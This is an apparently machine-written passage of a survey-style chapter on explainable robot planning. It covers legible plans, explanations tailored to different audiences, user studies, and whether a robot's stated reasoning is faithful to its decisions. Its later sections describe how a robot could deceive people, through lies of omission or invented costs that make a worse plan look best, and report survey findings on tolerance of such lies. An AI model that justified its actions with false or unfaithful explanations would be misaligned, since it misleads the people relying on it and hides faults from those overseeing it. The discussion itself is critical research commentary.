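*Legible* behaviour lets an observer quickly infer the robot's goal. Behaviour can be explicable, meaning that it matches what the observer expects, without being legible. If the robot always goes to the dishwasher first, whether to load a cup or take out a plate, an observer may fully expect the trip without knowing its purpose.

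Persiani and Hellström (2026), in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, model an observer who assumes that the robot is efficient. For each possible goal g, the observer compares the cheapest plan with the cheapest one that includes the actions seen so far:

R(g) = cost of the cheapest plan / cost of the cheapest plan that includes those actions

If all the goals were equally likely at first, the probability of a goal is then proportional to exp(R/τ). The smaller τ is, the more strongly the observer favours efficient explanations of what they see.

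Suppose the robot is either loading the cup, which takes six actions, or taking out a clean plate, which takes three: go to the dishwasher, open it and take out the plate. Both plans include a trip to the dishwasher, so if the robot goes there first, R is 1 for both goals and the observer can't tell them apart. The shortest plan for the cup also includes a trip to the table. For the plate, such a trip adds a fourth action, which lowers R to 3/4 = 0.75. With τ = 0.25, a robot that goes to the table first has a 73% chance of being there for the cup. So fetching the cup first makes the goal clear sooner, although it takes seven actions instead of six.

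The program generates up to 200 different plans for the true goal and averages each plan's legibility over all its steps. It then subtracts a penalty, γ (gamma), for every unit of cost and picks the plan with the highest score. The penalty turned out to be essential. These are the averages over nine standard planning domains, compared with the cheapest plans:

| Penalty γ | Legibility | Plan cost |
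|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.54 times | 2.09 times |
| 0.01 | 1.16 times | 1.36 times |
| 0.1 | 1.01 times | The same |

Without a penalty, some plans for stacking blocks were about six times as long as necessary, because the program could raise its score by repeating actions. In a kitchen domain, where the observer saw every action, plans became 43% more legible but 26% longer. In another domain, legibility could not be improved.

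These scores come from a simulated observer, and Persiani and Hellström leave it to future work to check whether people judge legibility the same way. But they cite earlier robot-arm experiments by Anca Dragan and colleagues, in which legible movements made collaboration more fluent and people preferred them to the most efficient ones.

A legible plan can still be puzzling in other ways. If the robot fetches the cup first, the teammate soon knows what it is doing, but then sees it put the cup down on the worktop in front of a closed dishwasher. Sreedharan and colleagues also discuss designing the environment so that the robot's best plan is the one people expect. For example, if the household leaves the dishwasher open, the robot's best plan is to fetch the cup and load it, as the teammate expected.

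## Matching the explanation to the person and the purpose

If the robot drops the cup, people other than the teammate may have questions. The engineer who wrote the domain model may want to know whether an action lacks a precondition, and whoever pays for the damage may want to know whether somebody knocked the robot's arm. "I need an empty hand to open the door" doesn't answer either question.

### Who asks, and what they need

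The three groups that Chakraborti and colleagues distinguish are end users, domain designers and algorithm designers. On most real projects the two kinds of designer are different people, and they may have no expertise in common. The survey matches the groups with explanations like this:

| | How the algorithm works | Help with reasoning about the model | Corrections to a mental model |
|---|---|---|---|
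| End user | No | Yes | Yes |
| Domain designer | No | Yes | Not applicable |
| Algorithm designer | Yes | No | No |

Causal links and contrastive explanations belong in the middle column.

"Not applicable" makes sense only if designers know what is in their own model, and they can be wrong about that. An engineer who forgot to include the action of putting the cup on the worktop may still believe the model contains it, and then needs a correction just as the teammate does. Experiments with the driving planner CW-Net showed that the "no" for end users in the first column is also too strict.

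The survey deliberately leaves out plans that fail, so its scheme has no place for someone investigating an accident. It has no bystanders either.

IEEE 7001, a 2022 standard from the engineering association IEEE on the transparency of autonomous systems, covers five groups: users, the general public (including bystanders), safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. It defines levels of transparency from 0 to 5 for each group, so that a buyer or regulator can ask for a certain level and check whether a robot reaches it.

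For users, level 1 is roughly a manual with examples of how the robot behaves. At level 3, they can ask the robot why it just did something and get an immediate answer. At level 4, they can ask what it would do in a given situation, and at level 5 it explains itself continuously and adapts its explanations to what they need to know. For accident investigators, the levels concern recorded data, and the higher levels require recording the robot's decisions as well as its sensor readings.

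The standard has no group for the people who write the domain model or the planner, because they have to supply the transparency. It also doesn't specify what a good answer contains. A robot that replied "I chose the best plan" might reach level 3 and still leave the teammate as puzzled as before.

Putting the two lists together, and adding the remote operator, gives the following:

| Explainee | Purpose | Most useful kind of explanation | Example |
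|---|---|---|---|
| Teammate or household user | Work alongside the robot | A fact from the domain model, or a comparison with the plan they expected | "The dishwasher is closed, and I need an empty hand to open it." |
| Remote operator | Decide whether to step in | Likely reasons for what the robot is doing now | "I've stopped because the door is jammed or I can't see the handle." |
| Author of the domain model | Find missing or wrong facts | The part of the model that rules a plan out | "No action in the model empties the hand." |
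| Developer of the planner | Find faults in the search or network | A trace of the decision process | "Dropped this branch: another reached the same state in five actions." |
| Bystander | Stay out of the way | The next action | "I'm about to open the dishwasher door." |
| Accident investigator | Establish what happened and why | A timed record with the reasons for decisions | "10:00:39: crash detected, hand empty. 10:00:43: tried to load the cup." |
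| Safety certifier | Decide whether the robot is fit for use | A rule that holds in every state, with evidence | "I open the door only when my hand is empty." |

One person can fit several rows of the table. The teammate who asks about the first trip to the dishwasher is planning their own work, but after the cup breaks they want the same record as an investigator. So when a robot chooses an explanation, it has to consider what the person is trying to do as well as their job title.

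### Four ways to measure success

Most experiments on these pairings measure one or more of four outcomes:

- **Satisfaction:** whether people like the explanation and feel that they understand it, according to a questionnaire.
- **Trust:** whether people say they would rely on the robot, or actually follow its advice.
- **Prediction:** whether people can tell what the robot will do next, which a researcher can check against what it does.
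- **Team performance:** how quickly or how well the person and the robot finish the job together.

Satisfaction is the easiest measure to collect, but it can be misleading. For example, people liked the conversational robot's explanations in stages, but the explanations didn't help them predict its remarks. People's ratings of their own understanding belong with satisfaction, because someone can feel sure of how a robot works and be wrong.

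The purposes in the table need different measures of a good explanation. An explanation for a teammate should improve team performance, and one for a certifier should improve prediction. A developer might dislike a search trace but still use it to find the fault.

### Brief reasons for remote operators

In *Explainable Autonomy* (2018), Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues tested explanations for people who supervise underwater vehicles. The operator can't see the vehicle, and its messages arrive late or not at all. So when it starts to spiral upwards, there may be several plausible reasons, and the system has to decide how many to mention.

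The explanations come from an expert who watched recordings of missions and said aloud why the vehicle was doing each thing. The researchers turned this commentary into a decision tree. When an operator types a question, the program compares the tree with the state of the mission so far and gives each possible reason a confidence of high (over 80%), medium or low (under 40%). It then fills in fixed sentence templates. The customers, who include the military and energy companies, prefer these to freely generated text because the wording doesn't vary.

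The study compared three styles. If the vehicle spirals up, the brief style gives two possible reasons: it is getting a GPS fix, or it is moving to a safe depth. The detailed style adds that the GPS fix comes at the start of a survey and improves the quality of the data. A third style gives only the likeliest reason, in detail. Twenty-one people who worked on software for underwater vehicles, seven for each style, watched three videos of missions and rated what they had read:

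| | Several reasons, detailed | One reason, detailed | Several reasons, brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helped me understand how the vehicles work (out of 7) | 5.05 | 4.81 | 5.57 |
| Helped me understand what they were doing (out of 7) | 5.57 | 5.19 | 6.14 |
| Satisfaction (out of 7) | 5.56 | 5.51 | 6.06 |
| Trust (out of 100) | 76.7 | 68.4 | 72.0 |

Explanations that gave several brief reasons were rated significantly higher on both questions about understanding. The differences in satisfaction and trust were not significant. Participants only gave opinions and did not have to predict what a vehicle would do. The results are only weak evidence of what operators like, because each style had seven people and the test seems to have counted several ratings from each person separately.

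The second video suggests why giving only one reason is risky. The most likely reason changed during the mission as more data came in, so people who had heard only the first reason saw the explanation change. People who had heard the whole list had already heard the new reason. But the group given one detailed reason improved steadily, and by the last video it had the highest score for understanding how the vehicles work. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues suggest that this style might suit less urgent situations.

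An earlier study of song recommendations found that people did best with explanations that were both complete and detailed. The operators already knew a great deal about underwater vehicles, so they may have learned nothing new from the details, but someone who had never dealt with a robot might have wanted them.

### Novices, experts and explanations during the task

*The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2021) measured how explanations affected people's work. A person and a simulated robot had to build a house in the computer game Minecraft out of 89 blocks and other parts. The robot could fetch materials and make some of the parts, but only the person could build the house.

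The robot decided with two small decision trees. One inferred what the person was doing, and the other used that to choose the robot's next action. This let the researchers offer two kinds of explanation, a short phrase giving the result of the decision and the tree itself with the active path highlighted. For the cup, the phrase would be "Going to open the dishwasher", and the tree would show that the robot had checked the door first and what it would have done if the door had been open.

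In the first of two experiments, 48 people watched about ten minutes of play with each kind of explanation and with none. Every two minutes the screen went blank and they answered questions about what was going on, how the robot made decisions and what it would do next. In the second experiment, 30 other people built the house three times, once with each kind of explanation and once without.

Before that, everyone had built the house alone. Their times fell into two clusters, so the researchers called the 17 faster people experts and the 13 slower ones novices. Compared with no explanation, the results were:

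| Outcome | Short phrase | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the robot's decisions (watching) | Better | Better |
| Predicting its behaviour (watching) | No significant change | Better |
| Novices' building time | Faster | No significant change |
| Experts' building time | Slower (both kinds taken together) | Slower (both kinds taken together) |
| How intelligent the robot seemed | No significant change | More intelligent |

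The tree was the only explanation that helped onlookers predict the robot, but it didn't help novices build the house. Onlookers had nothing else to do, whereas a builder has to stop building to study a diagram. Novices were also significantly faster with the phrase than with the tree.

Experts were slower when they had explanations. Paleja and colleagues think that these players could already guess what a helpful robot would do, so the explanation took up their attention and helped them little. In another comparison, half of the participants could see both trees, including the robot's inference about what they were doing, and the other half saw only the tree that determined its actions. Experts who saw both were slower, which fits this account.

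Even so, both novices and experts rated the robot with the tree as a better teammate than the robot that explained nothing, and felt closer to it. A company that tested its robot only with questionnaires would therefore have picked the tree, even though it didn't make anyone faster.

The researchers divided participants into novices and experts after looking at the building times, and the resulting groups were small. Nobody was a real beginner, because everyone had played Minecraft for at least 20 hours. "Expert" here means someone good at the task, whereas the underwater operators were experts on the machine and a planning engineer is an expert on the algorithm. An engineer who has never stacked a dishwasher might need the teammate's explanation in the kitchen and the search trace at work.

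In 2026, Fernandes and Sardinha tried something similar with a robot policy learned by a program rather than written by researchers. It gave explanations as text or speech while people with gaming experience worked with it in a standard test environment. The explanations did not significantly improve performance, though there were preliminary signs that their usefulness depended on expertise.

If a person's attention is divided, the robot can wait to explain until the work is done. *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (Gu, Siu and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for Minecraft that lets people go back over an episode and analyse what their artificial teammate did. In the kitchen, the robot could show the tree once the dishwasher was running. That would be too late to help a teammate standing in the robot's way, but it could help them predict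 what the robot will do next time.

### Explanations for a team leader

Another approach is to fit the explanation to the person's role in the team. Kap's (2022) Delft University of Technology thesis, *The Influence of Adapting an Agent's Explanation Style*, tested this in a simulated disaster. A participant led a team with a search robot and a rescue robot on a map with 21 survivors. The robots gave a reason whenever they acted on their own, offered advice or asked for it.

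Kap first had people rank several types of explanation for each situation. These three did best, shown here with the cup:

- **Main factor:** "I'm opening the dishwasher because it's closed."
- **Contrast:** "I'm opening the dishwasher first because fetching the cup first would take seven actions instead of six."
- **Confidence:** "I'd leave that pan out. I'm 80% sure it won't fit."

The main factor ranked first in every situation, so a robot that always used the top choice would have had nothing to adapt. The rankings also didn't change significantly when people imagined themselves as the robot instead of the leader. So Kap had the adaptive robot alternate between the top two choices, which were main factor and contrast for its own actions, and main factor and confidence for advice. A second version chose its types of explanation at random. Half of the 46 participants worked with each version.

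| | Random types | Adapted types | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (out of 7) | 4.84 | 5.32 | Yes |
| Survivors saved | 34.4% | 36.2% | No |
| Awareness of the situation (out of 100) | 82.1 | 83.9 | No |
| Times the leader followed the robot's advice | 6.2 | 4.7 | Yes |

Kap measured awareness by pausing the task halfway through and asking leaders where the robot was, what it was doing and what it would do next. The adaptive robot's leaders were also more satisfied with the explanations and found the robot easier to understand. But they were no better at answering these questions and saved about as many people as the other leaders.

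They also followed the robot's advice less often, although they scored higher on the trust questionnaire. The thesis gives medians for following advice that point the other way, 5 for the random version and 6 for the adaptive one, but the test statistic agrees with the averages, so the medians have probably been swapped. Perhaps leaders who understand the reason for advice feel more able to turn it down.

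The experiment provides less evidence about adaptation than its title suggests. One robot used the types of explanation that people had ranked highest, and the other chose types arbitrarily. A robot that gave everyone the most popular type, without adapting, might have done just as well. All the participants were students or recent graduates under 30, so the experiment can't show how an experienced rescue leader would respond.

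### What people expect from a robot's appearance

The same person may expect different reasons from different robots. In *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, Kopecka and Such (2025) showed each of 180 people in the UK a picture of one of three household robots. Each person read about ten chores the robot had done, such as watering a plant, and wrote the explanation they would expect it to give for each one.

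The researchers then sorted the 1,800 answers by whether they implied that the robot had a mind, meaning that it could perceive, think, want, feel or choose:

| Robot | Human-likeness (out of 100) | Explanations that implied a mind |
|---|---|---|
| HSR, which has one arm and a gripper | 10 | 64% |
| Nao, a small humanoid | 46 | 72% |
| Nadine, modelled closely on a woman | 97 | 74% |

These shares are high partly because the definition is broad. "The fridge was empty" counted, for example, because the robot must have perceived it. The difference between the robots is more informative, but the correlation with human-likeness was weak (0.18). The study also used only one robot for each level of human-likeness, so something else about Nadine or HSR could have caused the difference.

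Some smaller differences matter for how an explanation is worded. People more often expected HSR to mention sensors or scanning. The more human a robot looked, the less often they expected it to say that somebody had told it to do the job. Robots' feelings came up only four times, and only two answers presented the action as a choice between alternatives.

That last number is probably weak evidence against contrastive explanations, because participants were describing what a robot would say about an ordinary chore. They weren't puzzled by anything and had no foil in mind. Kopecka and Such point out that the explanation people expect may not be the one they would prefer or find most useful.

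A designer could have good reason to go against expectations. If a robot that looks like Nadine says "I saw that the cup was dirty", its teammate may assume that it sees as well as a person does and would also notice a crack. The robot would claim less if it said "My camera detected a stain". Kopecka and Such suggest this sort of wording when people are likely to overestimate a robot, a risk that is greater when it looks human.

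### Robots that enforce rules

Security robots give orders to people who never chose to work with them. IEEE 7001 would group these people with passersby as members of the general public, but unlike passersby, they want to know whether the robot is treating them fairly.

Psychologists separate *distributive* fairness, which is about who gets what, from *interactional* fairness, which is about how somebody treats you while applying a rule, including whether they give you a reason. Ye and Robert studied both kinds for security robots in *Trusting Security Robotic Authority* (2026). Clear explanations and consistent enforcement increased people's trust in robots in authority, according to *Robots are enforcing rules. How they treat people matters* (UMSI, 2026), a summary from the University of Michigan School of Information.

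Suppose a visitor hands the kitchen robot a wooden chopping board and the robot refuses to put it in the dishwasher. The robot could give the reason for the rule by saying "Wood cracks in the dishwasher." It could then add "I leave out everybody's wooden things," so the visitor knows the rule applies to everyone. The second sentence explains nothing about the robot's plan, and a designer using a scheme based only on the algorithm, the model and the plan would have no reason to include it.

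Trust in such a robot is different from obedience. Valentina Pitardi, a marketing researcher at Surrey Business School, reports in SKEMA's interview *Pr. Valentina Pitardi* that people generally comply less with robots than with humans because they feel less fairly treated. An explanation that makes the treatment seem fairer might therefore raise compliance as well, but to test this, a study would have to count how many people obeyed.

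A robot can give a clear and polite explanation while enforcing a bad rule or applying a good one to the wrong person, so a good explanation doesn't mean the person should accept the decision. In those cases, the person needs some way to dispute it, such as the name of whoever set the rule.

### When more trust is dangerous

Many of these experiments treat higher trust as a success. That is reasonable if people trust the robot less than it deserves, but people can also trust a robot far too much. I-Connect007 reported on a 2016 study in which people in a mock building fire followed an "Emergency Guide Robot" after it had proved unreliable. Some did so even after hearing that it had broken down.

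The problem persisted ten years later. Turlock Journal's *Why people in an experiment followed flawed robots into mortal danger* reports that nearly three in five participants in a virtual-reality experiment led by the University of California, Merced, followed a robot into mortal danger. They did so after watching it lose its way and hearing it admit its mistakes. Honest statements about past errors were therefore not enough to stop most people from relying on the robot.

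The aim should be trust that matches how reliable the robot is, which researchers call *calibrated* trust. Suppose the kitchen robot loads 98% of mugs safely but only 70% of wine glasses, and the teammate leaves both to it. After the robot explains that it can't judge how hard to grip thin glass, the teammate starts loading the glasses by hand. The teammate's score on a trust questionnaire would probably fall, and fewer glasses would break.

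To test for this, an experiment needs a robot that is sometimes wrong, so that the researcher can check whether people rely on it more when it is right. The experiment with commanders judging routes through a damaged building paid for correct judgements, but all of its routes were possible. An average trust score, like those from the underwater and disaster studies, can't show whether an explanation improves judgement or just makes the robot more persuasive.

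An explanation that lowers trust may be the most valuable kind for an operator or a certifier. For example, if a vehicle's stated reason for surfacing makes no sense in the current mission, the operator has found a fault.

### Should the robot adapt to each person?

The best evidence for adapting explanations to the person is that the same explanation sped up one group in the Minecraft study and may have slowed another. People in the guide robot trial also differed in how much commentary they could take in. A person's needs change over time, too. A teammate who has heard every day for a week that the robot has only one hand no longer needs to be told, but a guest does.

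Adapting only helps if the robot guesses correctly, and the required certainty depends on what happens when it is wrong. Suppose the full explanation of the cup takes 8 seconds and a short one takes 3. With probability *p*, the short one is enough. Otherwise the mistake costs another *c* seconds. The short explanation is better on average if:

3 + (1 − p) · c < 8

If the teammate just asks again, and that takes 10 seconds, the robot should give the short version whenever *p* is above 50%. If the teammate says nothing, misunderstands and walks into the open door, that might be as bad as losing 50 seconds, and the robot should give the short version only when *p* is above 90%.

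A robot often won't know how much a person already understands. If they have just met, it may have only the person's age, clothes or manner to go on, and these are poor guides to what they know about dishwashers. *Theory of Mind for Explainable Human-Robot Interaction* (Bauer, Gachot and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 study which found that language models were not reliable at reasoning about what people think of a robot's behaviour. Today's models are much stronger, but they still can't tell from a glance what a stranger knows.

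Asking people how much detail they want is safer than having the robot guess from their apparent expertise. The robot can start with one sentence and offer more, or let people set the level of detail themselves, as with the settings for verbalisation. People can change a setting if they pick the wrong one, but they may never find out that the robot has classed them as novices.

The other objection is that different people get different accounts. After the cup breaks, the robot might tell its owner, "The cup was wet and slipped", and tell the repair engineer, "My grip was 20% weaker than it should have been." Both statements could be true. But the owner, who has heard only the first, will dry the next cup more carefully and won't think to ask the robot's manufacturer to replace the broken one.

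Model reconciliation offers partial protection, because every correction has to agree with the robot's own model. The facts the robot gives two people can't contradict each other, but it can leave out different facts for each, and a manufacturer has an obvious interest in what the owner isn't told. A robot should therefore draw all its answers from the same record, log what it told each person, and let anyone involved ask for the fuller version. An investigator could then compare what the robot recorded about its grip with what it told the owner.

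A robot that adapts by learning which explanations people rate highly could become steadily more likeable without becoming more useful. In both the Minecraft and disaster experiments, ratings went up without a matching improvement in the work. The robot's explanations could also become less accurate without anyone noticing. Bauer and colleagues reviewed eight studies of how people and robots reason about each other's beliefs and intentions. All eight included evaluations with people, but none examined whether the explanations matched the robot's internal reasoning.

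## Whether an explanation is true to the robot's reasoning

The teammate asks why the cup robot opened the dishwasher before fetching the cup. It could give either of these answers:

- "I need an empty hand to open the door."
- "I didn't want a dirty cup dripping on the floor while I opened the door."

Both explanations fit what the teammate saw, but only one gives the real cause, because the robot's domain model contains nothing about drips. An explanation is *plausible* if it sounds right, but it is *faithful* only if it reports what actually produced the decision.

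To find out which answer is faithful, someone has to change the supposed cause and see whether the behaviour changes. Watching the robot do this one job isn't enough. The robot still opens the door first when the cup is dry, so drips weren't the reason. But if an engineer removes the empty-hand precondition, the planner returns the five-action plan, which starts with the cup.

In *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, Sheh and Monteath (2018) point out that infinitely many explanations can fit a decision, but only one matches the process behind it. They call an explanation *introspective* if its information comes from that process, and a *post-hoc rationalisation* if its information comes from something observing the process from outside.

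A faithful explanation can still be wrong about the world. The screen in Motional's test car correctly showed that the planner was reacting to a stopped vehicle, but no such vehicle was there. The safety driver's explanation, that the car was reacting to a traffic cone, was more plausible but would have left the fault undiscovered.

### How the real cause gets lost

A surrogate is unfaithful wherever it disagrees with the robot, for example when the cup robot's surrogate opens the door with a full hand. Sheh and Monteath warn that, in general, the only way to find these disagreements is to test more situations.

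A surrogate can predict every one of the robot's actions correctly and still give the wrong reason for them. Suppose a light inside the dishwasher comes on whenever the door opens, and the log records both. A decision tree could predict the robot's actions from the light without error, even though the robot's decisions depend on the door. The robot would then say it went to the table because the light was on.

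An explanation from a domain model is faithful only if the robot planned with that model. A learned network has no table of preconditions, but an engineer could write one afterwards and use it to explain the network's behaviour. Sreedharan and colleagues note that one could call this a form of lying, since the robot never used the table to decide. One could say the same of minimal explanations, which may rely on a person's false beliefs to stay short. The researchers reserve the word "lie" for information the robot knows to be false.

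Simplifying the model can still cause trouble later. The explanation of the cup plan left the teammate believing the battery was full. That belief made no difference to that job, but it would matter if the teammate then sent the robot on a long errand.

A log of actions without reasons also omits the cause, so a language model given only the cup robot's six logged actions can't determine which of the two answers is true.

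### Reasons learned from people playing a game

In *Automated Rationale Generation*, Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019) deliberately built a system that explains a program's actions without access to their real cause. The program plays Frogger, an arcade game in which a frog has to cross a busy road and a river.

The researchers had people play a game that paused for ten seconds after each move while the player said aloud why they had made it. Software transcribed the remarks, and the players corrected the text. The researchers then trained a network to turn a game situation and a move into the kind of sentence a player would say. For one move to the right, its explanation was that there were cars to the left and in front.

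That is a sensible reason for a person, but the program chose its moves by comparing action values. The network that generated the reasons received the board, the frog's position, the latest move and the number of lives left, but not the action values.

One version of the network received only the 7 × 7 squares around the frog, which were all the program needed to play well. Another received the whole board, so its explanations could mention a truck that had played no part in the program's choice. This second version was designed to give more detailed reasons, which participants preferred where the context allowed.

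Ehsan and colleagues say that their rationales need not reveal how the program decides. They argue that people also communicate well using reasons that don't match what happened in their brains, and that non-experts can follow such reasons in real time. They recommend adding other methods for anyone who needs a deeper technical explanation.

### Changing the text a robot writes

Some vision-language-action models write out their reasoning and then use that text as an input when choosing a movement. The text may therefore be what causes the movement, but it may also have no effect. *Do What You Say* (2025) introduced the term *embodied chain-of-thought faithfulness gap* for a mismatch between a robot's written plan and the outcome of its movements.

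Researchers change the text to test whether it caused the movement, because a match between the two doesn't prove that it did. Suppose the cup robot writes, "The dishwasher is closed and I have one hand, so I'll open it before I fetch the cup." A researcher keeps the camera images the same but replaces the text with "The dishwasher is open, so I'll fetch the cup." If the text controls the robot's movement, the robot should now go to the table.

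Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, did this with DeepThinkVLA, a model that controls a simulated robot arm in tasks such as putting a bowl in a drawer. They ran the same 100 episodes with different texts:

| Text the robot received | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Its own reasoning | 86% |
| Correct reasoning | 89% |
| Its own reasoning with actions reversed, such as "release" for "grasp" | 91% |
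| Gibberish | 90% |
| No text | 91% |

None of the differences was statistically significant, although 100 episodes are too few to rule out an effect of about ten percentage points. The robot did no worse when its text contained instructions to let go of things it had to pick up.

The researchers also compared the robot's stated intentions to grasp or release something with what its fingers did next. The fingers moved as stated in 9.0% of cases, moved the opposite way in 14.9%, and barely moved in the rest. Some of the cases with little movement may not be real mismatches, because a robot can write that it will pick up a pot well before it gets there. That delay explains the opposite movements less easily.

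Karnik and colleagues then used a second model to correct the reasoning while the robot was writing it. The share of correct statements about whether the robot was holding something rose from 69.3% to 90.2%. But the robot's success rate stayed at about 78% over 1,509 episodes, because the corrections turned 68 failures into successes and 77 successes into failures. So the text influenced the robot, but not in a way that followed from its meaning.

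The same model can depend on its reasoning text when nothing else gives it the right goal. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) gave the model a wrong instruction, which lowered its success rate. Supplying the reasoning for the right instruction recovered 47.8 percentage points of that loss.

### Text that matches a car's path without causing it

Driving models provide more evidence, because researchers can measure how far a change of text moves the planned path. A network may react to any new wording, so Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, subtracted the effect of a paraphrase:

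Δ = d(changed meaning) − d(paraphrase)

Here d is the distance between the paths planned with the original text and with the edited text. Comparing the results with the effect of blanking the car's cameras puts them on a common scale.

In Alpamayo 1.5, the model whose text NVIDIA recommends for safety audits, the most effective change to the text's meaning moved the path 19.46% as far as blanking the cameras did. Losing all vision is drastic, so a fifth of that effect is not negligible. In two other models, AutoVLA and ORION, changing the meaning had an average effect of only 3.26%. Deleting the text or replacing it with filler averaged 15.65%, so the presence of text mattered more than its meaning.

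Yet AutoVLA's text predicted the car's direction well. When the text described a move to the left or right, the path ended on that side in 187 of 202 scenes from one set of driving data. For Alpamayo 1.5, the two matched in only 71 of 155 scenes from another set, no better than a coin toss. Manalu and colleagues judged direction by where the path ended, which may wrongly count a mismatch when a car steers slightly left round an obstacle on a road that bends right. Still, a model's text can predict its path well without influencing it much.

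*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split in a driving simulator. Of the three models tested, ORION produced the text that agreed best with its actions. One text that made it brake shortened its planned path by an average of 0.437 m. The same words shuffled into nonsense shortened the path by 0.429 m, and the single word "depicts", repeated, shortened it by 0.846 m. The researchers concluded that ORION's text and actions agree because both respond to the same camera images.

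Alpamayo 1.5 did respond to the meaning of a text. On an empty road, a text about a pedestrian shortened its path over the next two seconds by 0.346 m, and a text about accelerating lengthened it by 0.083 m.

This kind of faithfulness can be dangerous when the text is wrong. With an obstacle ahead, the researchers gave Alpamayo 1.5 a text stating that the road was clear and that it should accelerate. Alpamayo hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials, although it always stopped when it used its own text. When a stopped car filled the lane, the false text had no effect. Nguyen and colleagues caution that the simulator looks different from the real roads on which Alpamayo learned to drive, so it may have relied on the text more than usual.

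The kitchen robot would face the same trade-off. If its text drives its actions and it wrongly writes that its hand is empty, it may pull at the dishwasher door while holding a cup. Ignoring the text would avoid that mistake, but then people couldn't learn from the text why the robot acted as it did.

Training can make a robot's explanations more consistent with what it sees and does. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) built a program that checks five links between what a car sees, writes and does, such as whether its path carries out the stated manoeuvre. When they rewarded a driving model only for accurate paths, 43.4% of its explanations were consistent throughout. When they also rewarded it for passing the checks, the share was 61.4%, though the average path error rose slightly, from 4.17 to 4.32.

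However, they show that consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. A model could write a perfectly consistent account and still compute its path some other way. In a harder test, they edited hazards such as falling cyclists into 66 scenes. Their model's text and path both responded in 7.6% of cases (about five scenes), compared with 4.6% (about three) for Alpamayo 1.5. A gap of about two scenes is weak evidence that the models differ, and both failed in most scenes.

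### When corrections no longer have to be true

In model reconciliation, every correction has to agree with the robot's own model. Chakraborti and colleagues noted in 2017 that without this rule the method could deceive people. In a later paper, *(How) Can AI Bots Lie?*, Chakraborti and Kambhampati worked out how it could do so.

An honest explanation depends on the robot's model Π, the person's model Π_H and the plan π. To persuade someone, a robot needs only Π_H and π. It looks for any change to Π_H that makes π the best plan, whether or not the change is true. They distinguish two kinds of false correction:

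- In a *lie of omission*, the robot denies something that is in its model. The cup robot could say, "I can't put a cup down on the worktop." This rules out the seven-action plan, so the teammate doesn't have to compare six steps with seven.
- In a *lie of commission*, the robot makes something up, such as a fault in the dishwasher door.

A robot can even use a false explanation to justify a bad plan. Suppose the teammate knows about the door and the hand, and the robot wrongly chooses the seven-action plan. The robot could claim that each trip across the kitchen costs 3, when it really costs 1. The bad plan would then cost 11 and the good one 12, so the teammate would accept the bad plan as the best.

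Inventing facts makes the search much harder, because the robot can no longer consider only real differences between the two models. Denying facts is easier to compute. Chakraborti and Kambhampati stress that a robot won't tell such lies by accident, since somebody has to program it to. Leaving things out is the exception, because minimal explanations already do it.

### What people said about such lies

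In *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?*, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2019) asked people to imagine a search of a building after an earthquake. One searcher takes a long route because rubble blocks the shorter ones. A true explanation has to list every pile of rubble, but the searcher could instead make one false statement, that a certain door is blocked.

One group of 49 people imagined telling this lie to a human teammate, a second group of 50 judged a robot that told it to a human, and a third group of 48 imagined telling it to a robot. Participants leaned towards accepting the lie, and about 60% approved when the listener was a robot. When the researchers added that the teammate would probably find out, approval weakened only in the two groups with a human listener.

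People were more comfortable with an explanation that was true but played no part in the planning, namely that the two halves of the building weren't connected in that area. Only 15% objected when one person gave it to another, and support was about ten percentage points higher when a robot gave it instead.

The survey probably overstates how much lying people would tolerate from a robot. None of the respondents had been lied to, and the question about the false statement told them that it would explain the route more effectively. AIhub's *Will humans accept robots that can lie?* (2024) reports that later research on robot lies also used written scenarios, and that the researchers called for tests with videos or role play. One of them, Rosero, warned that technology able to hide its capabilities could manipulate users in ways its developers never intended.

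### Acceptance or truth

Sheh and Monteath argue that a service robot doesn't always have to give its user the true explanation. The user wants to understand the robot's behaviour, feel comfortable with the robot and use it more effectively. They say an explanation the user is likely to understand or accept may serve these aims better, as long as it plausibly fits the robot's behaviour in the situations where people are likely to see it.

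The best argument for this view is that a faithful explanation can be useless. A printout of all a network's internal numbers would be faithful, but nobody would learn anything from it. Sakai and Nagai imagine a robot that solves a difficult mathematics problem with a complex formula, then explains the answer with a diagram. The robot didn't use the diagram to find the answer, but the diagram helps the user understand the solution. Similarly, "I need an empty hand" could help the teammate predict a robot whose network contains no such rule.

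The argument for true explanations is that people act on them. Suppose the robot actually goes to the dishwasher first because its network has learned to head for the largest object in view. An owner who believes the answer about the empty hand might buy a second arm, and the robot would still go to the dishwasher first. Sheh and Monteath themselves consider it vital to know whether an explanation is introspective when people use it to correct faults, predict how critical systems will behave or hold someone accountable. They add that users may be unable to tell introspective explanations from other kinds.

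The problem is worse when the robot is to blame, because the explanation people accept most readily may be the one that hides the fault. Sakai and Nagai give the example of a robot that breaks a cup, buys a new one and explains that the old cup was dirty. The owner may be satisfied with that explanation and never learn that the robot broke the cup.

The argument for acceptable explanations justifies simplifying and using familiar terms, but not stating falsehoods. It depends on people using the explanation only for ordinary behaviour, which a robot can't know when it answers. A teammate who wants reassurance may later be looking for the cause of an accident. A robot can still give the simple answer first, as long as it doesn't present a helpful comparison as the actual cause and keeps a record of the real reason if it has one.

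Chakraborti and Kambhampati compare deception by robots to deception in medicine, where an ancient text attributed to Hippocrates advised doctors to conceal most things from their patients. Support for such deception has declined, partly because it erodes trust. They conclude that designers should either avoid building deceptive robots or get people's consent beforehand, and should show that the benefits last over many interactions.

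### A scoresheet for explanations

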